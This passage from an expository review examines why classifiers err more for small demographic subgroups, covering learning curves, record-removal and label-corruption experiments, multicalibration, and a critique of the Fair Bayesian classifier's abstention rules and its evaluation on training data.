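The split is also less clean for yes-or-no labels, because a model that doesn't predict the best label is sometimes right by luck. In the cell with three records, the expected error of 38.6% is made up of 21.6 points of variance and only 17.0 points of noise. With 300 records, the error is 30%, and practically all of it is noise. The noise term therefore rises as the variance falls, even though the features are just as informative.

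### Learning curves

To estimate what more data would achieve, Chen and colleagues trained models on larger and larger samples and fitted a *learning curve* to each group's error:

$$\text{error}_a(n_a) = \alpha_a n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a$$

The first term approaches zero as the number of records $n_a$ grows. The second, $\delta_a$, is the error that no amount of similar data would remove.

On the Adult dataset, a random forest missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Its false positive rates were 3.3% for women and 11.1% for men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the gap in missed high earners by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimated that with unlimited data, this gap would be about 4 percentage points and the gap in false positives about 8. More data would therefore remove about a third of the remaining gap in missed high earners and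 essentially none of the gap in false positives. The estimate for missed high earners is rough, since the women's miss rate alone has a reported uncertainty of ±6.4 points.

Noise probably causes part of the remaining error. The lowest achievable error, estimated with a nearest-neighbour method, was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, few of whom are high earners.

The mortality study used doctors' and nurses' notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they were only 3% of the total and White patients were 71%. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but very different error rates. Larger training sets reduced the error in every group and narrowed some of the gaps.

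Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those in the "other" category. The supplement to *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* estimates that more records would not help these patients and recommends collecting new features, such as laboratory results. In a third case, a model predicted ratings from the text of book reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the model's squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. The fitted values of $\delta$ were almost equal (0.0013 and 0.0011), which suggests that in this case more reviews of women's books could close the gap.

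Estimates of $\delta$ are unreliable because the first term dominates at the sample sizes available in practice. Two learning curves can also cross twice, so a gap that is narrowing now may later reverse and widen.

The curve also treats each group as if it learned only from its own records. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for the size of the whole dataset, $n$:

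$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2 n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2 n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

If $\tau_g$ is large and $\sigma_g$ is small, a record from outside the group helps the group almost as much as a record from a member. The formula applies only above some minimum group size, so it can't be used for a cell of three records.

### Removing records and corrupting labels

Ceccon and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against blaming subgroup error on a shortage of minority records. In one experiment, they removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group's records from the training data and left the test data intact. In another, they kept the records but changed 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative.

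They used five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images, and ran each experiment ten times. The tabular models were logistic regression, random forests and support vector classifiers (which separate the two outcomes with a boundary). They measured gaps between groups in the rate of positive predictions, in sensitivity (the share of positives detected) and in balanced accuracy. The table gives the sensitivity gap for logistic regression in percentage points and the AUC for predicting group membership from the other features.

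| Dataset and groups | Original gap | 80% of records removed | All removed | 20% of positives changed | All changed | Proxy AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Communities and Crime, race | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Census employment, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
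| German Credit, age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |

Removing 80% of a group's records barely changed any of the gaps, and removing all of them significantly widened only the gap between women and men in the Adult dataset. Wrong labels widened the gaps much more, especially where proxies were strong. In the chest X-ray images, the model could identify a patient's sex almost perfectly. Removing all the women there raised the gap from 1 to 6 points, while changing all their positive labels raised it to 48.

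Strong proxies let the model apply the wrong pattern to one group only. When Ceccon and colleagues changed all the positive labels for women in Adult, sensitivity fell from 53% to 5% for women but only from 61% to 60% for men. The short version of the study, *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?* (2025), reports that removing the strongest proxies one at a time reduced the AUC for predicting sex from 0.93 with 13 features to 0.56 with five, and that wrong labels then widened the gap less. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports a similar pattern for medical images, with no significant harm from wrong labels when the AUC for group membership was below 0.9.

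Wrong labels can still do harm when the gap is narrow. In COMPAS, changing all the positive labels left the gap almost unchanged at 15 points, but sensitivity fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. With weak proxies, the wrong labels made predictions worse for both groups.

The sizes of the two interventions also can't be compared directly. Removing every woman from Adult and changing a fifth of the women's positive labels both produced a gap of 21 points, but the experiment doesn't show which is more likely in real data. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that leaving a group out of the training data may be better than including it when 20% of its positive labels are wrong. Only one of the six tabular comparisons, for marital status in Adult, favoured leaving the group out by more than the reported standard deviation.

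### Why missing records may do little harm

A model shared by all groups can learn about one group from another group's data. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when two groups share a linear predictor and their features have the same spread and correlations, the expected extra error from a finite sample is equal for both, even if one group is much smaller.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested when a group's share of the training data affects accuracy. They further trained pretrained image and text models on datasets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether they made up none or all of this further training data. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its further training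 included none of them. The effect was larger when the pretrained model already represented the two groups differently. A group's share in the original training data did not predict the size of the effect.

These results make it hard to defend the general claim that models predict less accurately for small groups because those groups are small. They don't settle the question for rare combinations of features, because the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, like the 2023 correlations between sparsity and underprediction, compare averages for whole groups.

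Removing 80% of the women from Adult still leaves about 2,300 in the training data, plenty to estimate patterns that most women share. But a cell with five women would be left with one. Suppose 5% of high-earning women are in such cells and the model's sensitivity for them falls by 20 points. Average sensitivity for high-earning women then falls by one point, which is less than the run-to-run variation of about two points in the measured gap between women and men.

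Ceccon and colleagues also withheld the sensitive attribute from the models, so a woman could match men on every feature the model used and still have similar records after other women were removed. Logistic regression also gives a rare combination of features no weight of its own. The random forest could have separated such combinations, and its results were much the same. Its gap in Adult was 10 points at first, 12 with 80% of the women removed and 30 with all of them removed, but these figures are also averages over all women.

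A better test for rare combinations would remove records from selected cells and measure the error for new people in those same cells.

### Unequal outcomes from balanced data

Haider and colleagues ruled out unequal group sizes and wrong labels as causes of error by simulating 10,000 correctly labeled college applicants in two equal-sized groups with the same share of qualified people. Test scores were informative only for the first group and school grades only for the second. The model was not given the applicants' group membership.

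When the two features were equally informative, the model selected almost the same share of each group. Haider and colleagues then made grades a noisier measure than test scores. The table gives the results for a naive Bayes model.

| Share qualified in each group | Selected, first group | Selected, second group | False positive rate, first group | False positive rate, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
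| 25% | 21.1% | 15.4% | 0.3% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 49.9% | 49.4% | 3.0% | 25.9% |
| 75% | 78.3% | 85.6% | 13.6% | 61.3% |

In the first row, the model accepts about 84% of qualified applicants in the first group and only 40% in the second. Its total error in the second group is about 20%. A model built for that group alone would have an error of 12.6%, so most of the 20% is noise, and the other 8 points or so come from sharing a model with the first group. In the middle row, the groups have almost equal selection rates but very different errors, so an audit of selection rates alone would not detect the problem.

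The simulation has only two features and 10,000 records, so sampling error is negligible and the simulation isolates the effect of features that work better for one group. It is less clear how common such features are in real data. Haider and colleagues point to COMPAS, where a model using only the number of juvenile felonies was right about 61% of white defendants and 50% of Black defendants. But in the data Ceccon and colleagues used, 61% of white defendants did not reoffend, so predicting that none of them would reoffend would be just as accurate. The difference in accuracy between the groups may have little to do with how informative the feature is.

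### A solvable model of imbalance

*Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model that can vary each cause while holding the others fixed. Each group is a cloud of points in a space with one dimension per feature, and each has its own linear rule for assigning correct labels. A single linear classifier learns from both groups without data on group membership. For very large numbers of records and features, a small set of equations gives its accuracy in each group. The derivation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but simulations agree with it.

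The model has separate settings for the groups' relative size, the spread of each cloud, the share of positives, the link between group and label, the similarity of the two rules, and the number of records per feature. Three results matter here:

- Even when both groups follow the same rule, the classifier can be less accurate for the smaller group if group membership is linked to the label. This gap is larger when there are few records per feature.
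- Groups of equal size can have unequal accuracy if one is more spread out. A compact group with only 10% of the records can even have the higher accuracy.
- If the two rules are similar, splitting the data and training separate classifiers usually makes predictions worse for the smaller group.

The first result supports the idea that scarcity contributes to the error, although the removal experiments showed little effect of scarcity. This is possibly because Adult has several hundred training records for each of its 105 processed features, whereas the gap in the model is largest when records are scarce relative to features. The third result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that separate classifiers raised the error for both groups.

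Sarao Mannelli and colleagues propose training a classifier for each group with a penalty on the difference between the classifiers' weights, rather than training them separately. This is a form of partial pooling, and in their model it balanced accuracy and fairness better than reweighting the records.

The model uses smooth distributions without distinct feature combinations, so it can't be used to calculate the error for a particular rare combination. It does show that scarcity, spread and differing rules can each produce an error gap even when all the labels are correct.

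### Finding the cause of a particular gap

Suppose an audit has found a gap that is too large to be chance. The first two tests below need only the existing data.

**Varying the sample size** can show whether more records would reduce a subgroup's error. The modeller trains the model on random samples of, for example, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the records, repeats this several times at each size, and plots the error for each group. If the subgroup's error is still falling at the largest size, more records should help. If it has levelled off, the likely causes are noise, bias or wrong labels. The modeller then repeats the test, reducing only the subgroup's records. If the subgroup's error hardly changes, the model's predictions for it rely mainly on other people's records, and recruiting more of its members will do little to reduce its average error. The test doesn't measure error in the subgroup's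 rarest cells, some of which will remain nearly empty however many people the modeller recruits.

**Comparing groups within cells of similar size** can show whether cell size explains the gap in error. This test sorts new people by cell size, as in the direct test of rare combinations proposed earlier, but compares groups within each size band. Suppose the error in Adult is 35% in cells of 25 records or fewer, which hold 37% of non-white people and 9% of white people, and 20% in larger cells, for both groups. The overall error would then be 25.6% for non-white people and 21.4% for white people, and the whole gap would come from cell size. If the groups' error rates still differ within a size band, something else is contributing.

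People in small cells may also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the number of records. Researchers can check this by randomly removing records from some large cells until they are equally small, then retraining the model. If the error in these reduced cells rises to the level of the naturally small cells, scarcity is enough to explain the naturally small cells' error. If it stays lower, people in the naturally small cells are probably harder to predict for some other reason.

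A modeller can check for missing features by collecting a promising new one for a sample of people and testing whether it reduces the subgroup's error. If it does, the old features lacked information that matters for this group. The test must use people outside the training data, because a new feature also divides the data into more cells. The modeller can separately let the existing features have different weights in each group. An improvement suggests that the relation between features and outcome differs between groups. No improvement is harder to interpret, because the group may have too few records to estimate its own weights.

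A **label audit** checks a random sample of recorded outcomes from each group against a better source, such as the diagnosis of a second doctor who has not seen the model's predictions. The sample should include negative labels, because missed diagnoses are recorded as negatives. If labels are wrong more often in one group, the earlier tests need repeating with corrected labels, because they measured error against incorrect ones.

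Statistical checks cannot replace this audit. Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure of label bias based on how well a model separates positives from negatives in each group, but it barely changed when they corrupted the COMPAS labels. They also acknowledge that such measures may not distinguish wrong labels from real differences between groups.

Correcting the small set of labels used to choose a model's cut-off can help even if the training labels stay wrong. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) tested this on mammograms by corrupting one group's training labels. When the model could not easily tell the groups apart, that group's sensitivity fell from 91.6% to 91.0% if the cut-off was chosen using correct labels, and to 82.6% if it was chosen using corrupted ones. When the model could tell the groups apart and the affected group was a minority,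 its sensitivity fell with either cut-off, so the training labels would need correcting too.

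## Checking predictions against the evidence for every subgroup

*Multicalibration* checks a model's probabilities within many overlapping subgroups and corrects any probabilities that are wrong. O'Neill and Costello's 2026 classifier instead tests yes-or-no predictions against the evidence for every subgroup in the data, and makes no prediction for a cell when neither answer passes.

### How multicalibration works

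A model is calibrated for a group if its probabilities match the observed frequencies there. For example, of the members given a probability of 70%, about 70% have the target. This is a weak requirement for a large group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a group in which half the members are certain to have the target and the other half certain not to. A model that gives everyone in this group a probability of 50% is calibrated for it, even if the features clearly identify the two halves.

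Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within every subgroup of a chosen collection. For each subgroup $S$ and each predicted probability $v$, the condition is

$$\left|\,v-\text{true rate among members of } S \text{ with prediction } v\,\right|\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The model may break this condition for a share $\varepsilon$ of each subgroup's members.

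The algorithm starts by predicting 50% for everyone. It then goes through the subgroups and compares predictions with outcomes among members with similar predictions. If the average prediction is too far off, the algorithm shifts those members' predictions by the size of the error, and it repeats the check until every subgroup passes. To predict new cases, *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) stores the corrections as a list and applies them in order.

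The loop can also start from an existing model. Suppose a model gives the office workers in the invented table 70% and the manual workers 30%, which is right for both groups. But among under-25s the true figures are 60% and 20%, so the loop lowers their predictions by 10 points. It raises the predictions for people aged 25 or over by the same amount. Next it checks women. The young office worker is now the only woman with a prediction of 60%, and she has the target. Taken literally, the rule would raise her prediction to 100% on the evidence of one record.

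### Small subgroups and large collections

To prevent corrections like this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set a minimum subgroup size and skip very small sets of people within each subgroup. With a tolerance of 10 points and predictions sorted into bands 10 points wide, the algorithm skips any set that contains less than 1% of its subgroup. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover the rarest combinations.

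A common way of measuring multicalibration error also gives small subgroups little weight. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the error in each subgroup by the subgroup's share of the population and reports the largest result. If the permitted error is 0.01, a subgroup with less than 1% of the population passes no matter how bad its predictions are.

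They also prove that the number of records needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for ordinary calibration. Halving the permitted error therefore requires about eight times as many records instead of four. This result applies when the number of subgroups can grow as the permitted error shrinks. For a fixed list of subgroups, the number of records still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, because a modeller can estimate a separate rate for each pattern of subgroup membership, but the number of patterns can double with each subgroup added to the list.

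The running time of the basic algorithm is proportional to the number of subgroups, which can be very large. Ten features with three values each define 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, subgroups, since each feature can take any of its values or stay open. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that faster methods exist for some structured collections, but that under standard cryptographic assumptions, running time must grow substantially in the general case. In practice, researchers usually check a short list of subgroups.

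In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets, each with 10 to 20 subgroups, and measured calibration error in the worst subgroup. The algorithms gave little or no improvement for models that were already well calibrated overall, such as logistic regression and random forests (between 0 and 0.01 on the Bank Marketing dataset). Poorly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes, usually improved by 0.05 or more, though simpler methods that ignore subgroups often did nearly as well.

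Multicalibration can also make a model worse. The algorithms overfit easily and need records that the model has not trained on. On a medical dataset of about 10,000 records, one algorithm raised a neural network's worst-subgroup error from 0.086 to 0.104 and lowered its accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. But *MCGrad* (2025) reports that multicalibration lowered error on the Bank Marketing dataset, and *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports improvements on all but one of its datasets.

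### The Fair Bayesian classifier

O'Neill and Costello object that multicalibration relies on noisy estimates for small subgroups, covers only the subgroups on its list and never abstains. Their Fair Bayesian classifier requires that everyone in a cell get the same label and that the number of positive labels in every cell and subgroup be statistically consistent with the data.

The classifier first estimates a range of plausible target rates for each cell. With a uniform prior, the rate for a cell with $K$ positives among $N$ records follows a Beta($K+1$, $N-K+1$) distribution. O'Neill and Costello also set a minimum width for this distribution, because conditions may change during data collection and the rate should remain somewhat uncertain even for a very large cell.

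Next, it works out how many positives a new sample of the same size might contain. The chance of exactly $k$ positives follows the Beta-binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(k)=\binom{N}{k}\frac{B(k+K+1,\;2N-k-K+1)}{B(K+1,\;N-K+1)}$$

Here $B$ is the beta function. The formula combines uncertainty about the rate with random variation in the new sample. The classifier discards the most extreme counts at each end, up to a total probability of $\alpha/2$ per end, and labels the remaining counts consistent with the data.

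Everyone in a cell gets the same label, so the number of predicted positives is either 0 or $N$. There are four kinds of cell, depending on whether the range includes 0, $N$, both or neither. The table uses an $\alpha$ of 0.00001, so a count of 0 or $N$ is ruled out if its probability is below 1 in 200,000.

| Positives in the cell | Chance of no positives in a new sample | Chance of all positives | Result |
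|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 1 in 2,600 | Practically zero | "No" |
| 90 of 100 | Practically zero | 1 in 2,600 | "Yes" |
| 3 of 6 | 4.9% | 4.9% | Ambiguous |
| 51 of 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero | Abstain |

The last two cells both have observed rates near 50%. In the cell with six records, a new sample of the same size could easily contain all positives or none, so either label is allowed. In the cell with 51 positives in 100 records, the plausible counts run from roughly 20 to 80, and the chance of all positives or of none is less than one in 10<sup>18</sup>, so there is enough evidence to rule out both labels. Cells split exactly in half are still ambiguous at 26 records, and the classifier abstains at 28.

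Larger subgroups then help settle the ambiguous cells. To find the plausible range for women in office work, for example, the classifier repeatedly draws a rate for each cell from its curve, draws the cells' relative sizes, and combines them. The total number of positive labels in the subgroup must fall within that range. If a "yes" for the six people would raise the total above the range for any subgroup they belong to, they must get a "no" unless the labels of other cells change.

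Thousands of these limits apply at once, so O'Neill and Costello use Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to find labels that satisfy all of them. Gurobi ranks the possible solutions by how well they match each cell's own majority label, with more weight for larger cells and clearer majorities. The cell with three positives in six has no majority, so it gets no weight. The classifier takes the 100 best solutions and selects the one that best fits the larger subgroups.

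During this search, the classifier still gives a provisional label to cells on which it will abstain, then replaces that label with "unable to predict" in the final output. The guarantee for a larger subgroup therefore covers labels that the classifier never issues. If more than half of a subgroup's members are in such cells, the classifier also relaxes the subgroup's limits.

Finally, the value of $\alpha$ depends on the data. A larger $\alpha$ means stricter limits, so O'Neill and Costello choose the largest value for which a solution exists, which was 0.0000001 for Adult and 0.000002 for COMPAS and Bank Marketing. Because the limits widen until some set of labels satisfies them, the classifier's error on this test is zero by construction.

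### Results on three datasets

The comparison models were a decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression with *proportional multicalibration*, which limits the error for each group relative to the group's rate. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023) developed this variant of multicalibration in *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration* because an error of 5 percentage points matters more for a group with a rate of 10% than for one with a rate of 50%.

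| | Adult | COMPAS | Bank Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cells where the classifier abstains | 50.4% | 9.6% | 11.3% |
| Number of such cells | 63 | 7 | 32 |
| Inconsistent subgroups, decision tree | 1.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent subgroups, neural network | 2.4% | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| Inconsistent subgroups, multicalibrated model | 2.7% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Inconsistent subgroups, Fair Bayesian | 0% | 0% | 0% |

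The tree and the neural network gave at most 1.3% of people in any dataset a label that the evidence for their cell ruled out. Most of the failures were in subgroups larger than a single cell, where they assigned too few or too many positive labels in total.

A subgroup can be inconsistent even when its labels are as accurate as possible. If it consists of several large cells with true rates of 30%, the most accurate labels are all "no", but the test rejects them because a subgroup with so many people should contain some positives. The 14.4% for the COMPAS tree therefore reflects both poor predictions and the ordinary effect of a cut-off.

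The 43.5% figure is weak evidence about multicalibration in general. O'Neill and Costello turned that model's probabilities into labels with a cut-off at the dataset's overall target rate, about 12% in Bank Marketing, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have labelled far too many people positive. The model's probabilities were also inaccurate in at least one cell, where only five of 737 clients took out a deposit. An accurate probability would be under 1%, but the model labelled all 737 positive. The results from Hansen and colleagues and from *MCGrad* suggest that this was a fault of the particular model or its settings.

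O'Neill and Costello also report how much the share of positive labels in each protected group differed from the true share. They call this multicalibration error, although it tests labels, not probabilities. They write that their classifier matched or beat the tree and the neural network in every group, but in their tables the neural network was closer to the true share in 6 of the 14 groups, in some cases by only 0.1 points.

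### The 103 women

One subgroup in the Adult dataset consists of 103 non-white married women aged 25 to 60 with high education, office jobs, a working week of 40 to 60 hours and low capital gains. Of these women, 34 are high earners. The decision tree and the neural network predict no high earners, and the multicalibrated model predicts 73. The plausible range is 2 to 67, so all three fail. The Fair Bayesian classifier predicts 10 and passes.

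The example shows that a model can give no positive labels to a group in which a third of the members have the target. O'Neill and Costello think regularisation probably prevented the tree and the network from learning the differences within the group. However, the 103 women can differ only in type of employer and country of origin, which have two values each, so there are at most four combinations. If high earners are a minority in all four, even a tree with no regularisation would predict no high earners.

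It is also a modest success for the Fair Bayesian classifier, whose prediction is at least 24 high earners, or 71%, too low. A prediction of ten passes only because the range is so wide. If the 103 women were a single cell, a conventional 5% test would give a range of roughly 22 to 48, and ten would fail. A smaller $\alpha$ limits false alarms across more than 50,000 subgroups, but it also lets a prediction pass when it misses most of a group's positives.

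### Accuracy without a held-out test

O'Neill and Costello report that their classifier was the most accurate model on all three datasets. The table adds the average cell size.

| Dataset | Records per cell | Fair Bayesian | Decision tree | Neural network | Multicalibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32.9 | 94.2% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 92.6% |
| Bank Marketing | 10.2 | 93.6% | 91.0% | 91.5% | 69.1% |
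| COMPAS | 3.6 | 77.6% | 67.4% | 68.7% | 68.5% |

These figures leave out everyone in a cell where the Fair Bayesian classifier abstains, which is half of the Adult dataset. The exclusion applies to all four models, so it doesn't by itself make the comparison unequal, but that classifier's abstentions determine which cases are left out.

More seriously, the Fair Bayesian classifier was scored on the same records it used to choose its labels. The other models trained on 80% of the records and were scored on all of them. O'Neill and Costello argue that this favours the other models, because most of their predictions are also for people they trained on. But those models used settings that cross-validation had selected to work well on new people, and such settings limit how closely a model can fit its training records.

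A model can score well on small cells without learning anything. Suppose the target is a coin toss and a model gives every record in a cell that cell's majority label. On average, it will correctly label 100% of the records in cells of one, 75% in cells of three and 69% in cells of five, but only 50% of new people. The Fair Bayesian classifier favors each cell's majority label, and its advantage is largest on COMPAS, where the average cell has fewer than four records.

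A fully grown decision tree trained on every record would be at least as accurate as the classifier on this test, because it would give every cell its majority label. No model that makes the same prediction for identical people can be more accurate on its training records. The 77.6% is therefore not evidence that the classifier would predict reoffending better than the other models, whose accuracy was 67% to 69%.

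O'Neill and Costello give two main reasons for not using a held-out test. The first is that consistency is a property of whole cells, and a random split would divide the members of a cell between training and test data. This is a fair reason to measure consistency on the full dataset, but not accuracy, which requires only a label and an outcome for each new person.

Their second reason is that the method protects against overfitting by design, because a small cell has a wide range of plausible rates. That range makes the cell ambiguous, but the classifier still labels ambiguous cells, despite their statement that it predicts only when the evidence is sufficient. The limits from larger subgroups may prevent some bad labels, but finding out how many requires new data.

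O'Neill and Costello leave a held-out evaluation for future work. It would be awkward to run because some test records would belong to cells with no training records. For a person in such a cell, the classifier creates two versions of the data, adding the person with a different outcome in each, and solves the whole problem again for both. It predicts a label if only one version has a solution or if both give the same label, and otherwise abstains. A simpler first test could use only people whose cells also occur in the training data.

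### Must labels reproduce a group's rate?

Suppose 70 of 100 people in a cell have the target. The chance that a new sample of 100 would contain only people with the target is less than one in ten billion, so the classifier rules out "yes". It also rules out "no", so it abstains, even though "yes" would be right for about 70% of new people in the cell.

The usual way to choose between actions is to compare their expected losses, as *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) does when it turns probabilities into decisions. If both kinds of error are equally bad, "yes" has an expected loss of 0.3 errors per person and "no" has an expected loss of 0.7. Abstaining is better only if passing the case to someone else has an expected loss below 0.3, including that person's mistakes. A reviewer who sees only the same features can't be right more than 70% of the time on average,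 but one who can find out more may do much better.

This comparison depends on the rate and the costs, while the consistency test also depends heavily on the number of records. In a cell where $m$ people have the target, the chance that a new sample of the same size has no positives is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{m}\frac{N+1-i}{2N+1-i}\approx\left(\frac12\right)^{m+1}$$

The approximation holds when $m$ is small compared with $N$. Under it, a large cell can have at most a roughly fixed number of exceptions, whatever its size. The limits at the level used for Adult are as follows.

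| Records in the cell | Most positives allowed for a "no" | Share of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 21% |
| 500 | 22 | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% |

The classifier abstains on a cell of 1,000 people if 30 of them have the target, even though "no" would be right for 97% of them. In the Adult dataset, it abstains on 63 cells, which have an average of 362 people. It abstains on a cell of that size once about 6% of its members are exceptions.

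O'Neill and Costello take the high abstention rate in Adult as a sign that the features may not be informative enough. That may be true of cells with positive rates near 50%, but cell size could also explain much of the abstention. They suggest more data as one remedy, but more records would usually increase abstention. At a positive rate of 10%, for example, a cell of 100 records gets a "no", while a cell of 1,000 gets no prediction.

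The principle depends on treating a set of labels as a forecast of how many people will have the target. But if 70% of a cell's members have the target, someone can label them all "yes" without believing that they all have it, because "yes" is the better guess for each of them. O'Neill and Costello use the same reasoning to justify giving everyone in a cell the majority label, which has the lowest expected error.

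Their principle is more persuasive when the rate is close to 50% or when the labels determine who receives something. In COMPAS, the classifier abstains on a cell of 126 men charged with misdemeanour battery. Since 45% of them reoffended, predicting "no" for all of them would be wrong nearly half the time, which is a good reason to look more closely. If a positive label meant a job interview, none of the 103 women would get one from the tree or the neural network, although 34 of them are high earners. A limit on each subgroup's total at least draws attention to this. Reporting the probability and the number of records behind it would also do so, without withholding a useful prediction.

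### Abstaining on small cells or large ones

Most methods abstain when a model has low confidence, which tends to affect small groups. The Fair Bayesian classifier tends to do the reverse. The next table compares it with a rule that predicts only when the more common outcome in a cell has at least a 95% chance of also being the more common one in the population. All three cells have a target rate of 80%.

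| Positives in the cell | Low-confidence rule | Fair Bayesian classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | Abstains (89% sure) | Ambiguous, but gives a label |
| 40 of 50 | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| 400 of 500 | "Yes" | Abstains |

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstaining from low-confidence predictions can increase existing disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. People in those groups lose the benefit of a prediction, or have to wait for a human decision, more often than others.

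Abstention can also widen the accuracy gap between groups among the people who get a prediction. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more. On one text dataset, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell because the models were often confident and wrong about its members.

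Jones and colleagues defined the groups in that study partly by the outcome, such as patients who had fluid around a lung but no chest tube, so the results may not carry over to rare feature combinations in tabular data. They also found a partial remedy. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for all groups before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy in every group.

O'Neill and Costello present their rule as a way to avoid penalising small groups. In Adult, it probably does abstain more often for white people, who are more often in large cells. But getting a label is not always a benefit. Someone in a large cell may get a human review even when the automatic answer would almost certainly be right. The young woman in the office, however, would probably get a label. Her cell has one record, so both labels pass its test, and her label depends on one person's outcome and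 any limits from the larger subgroups.
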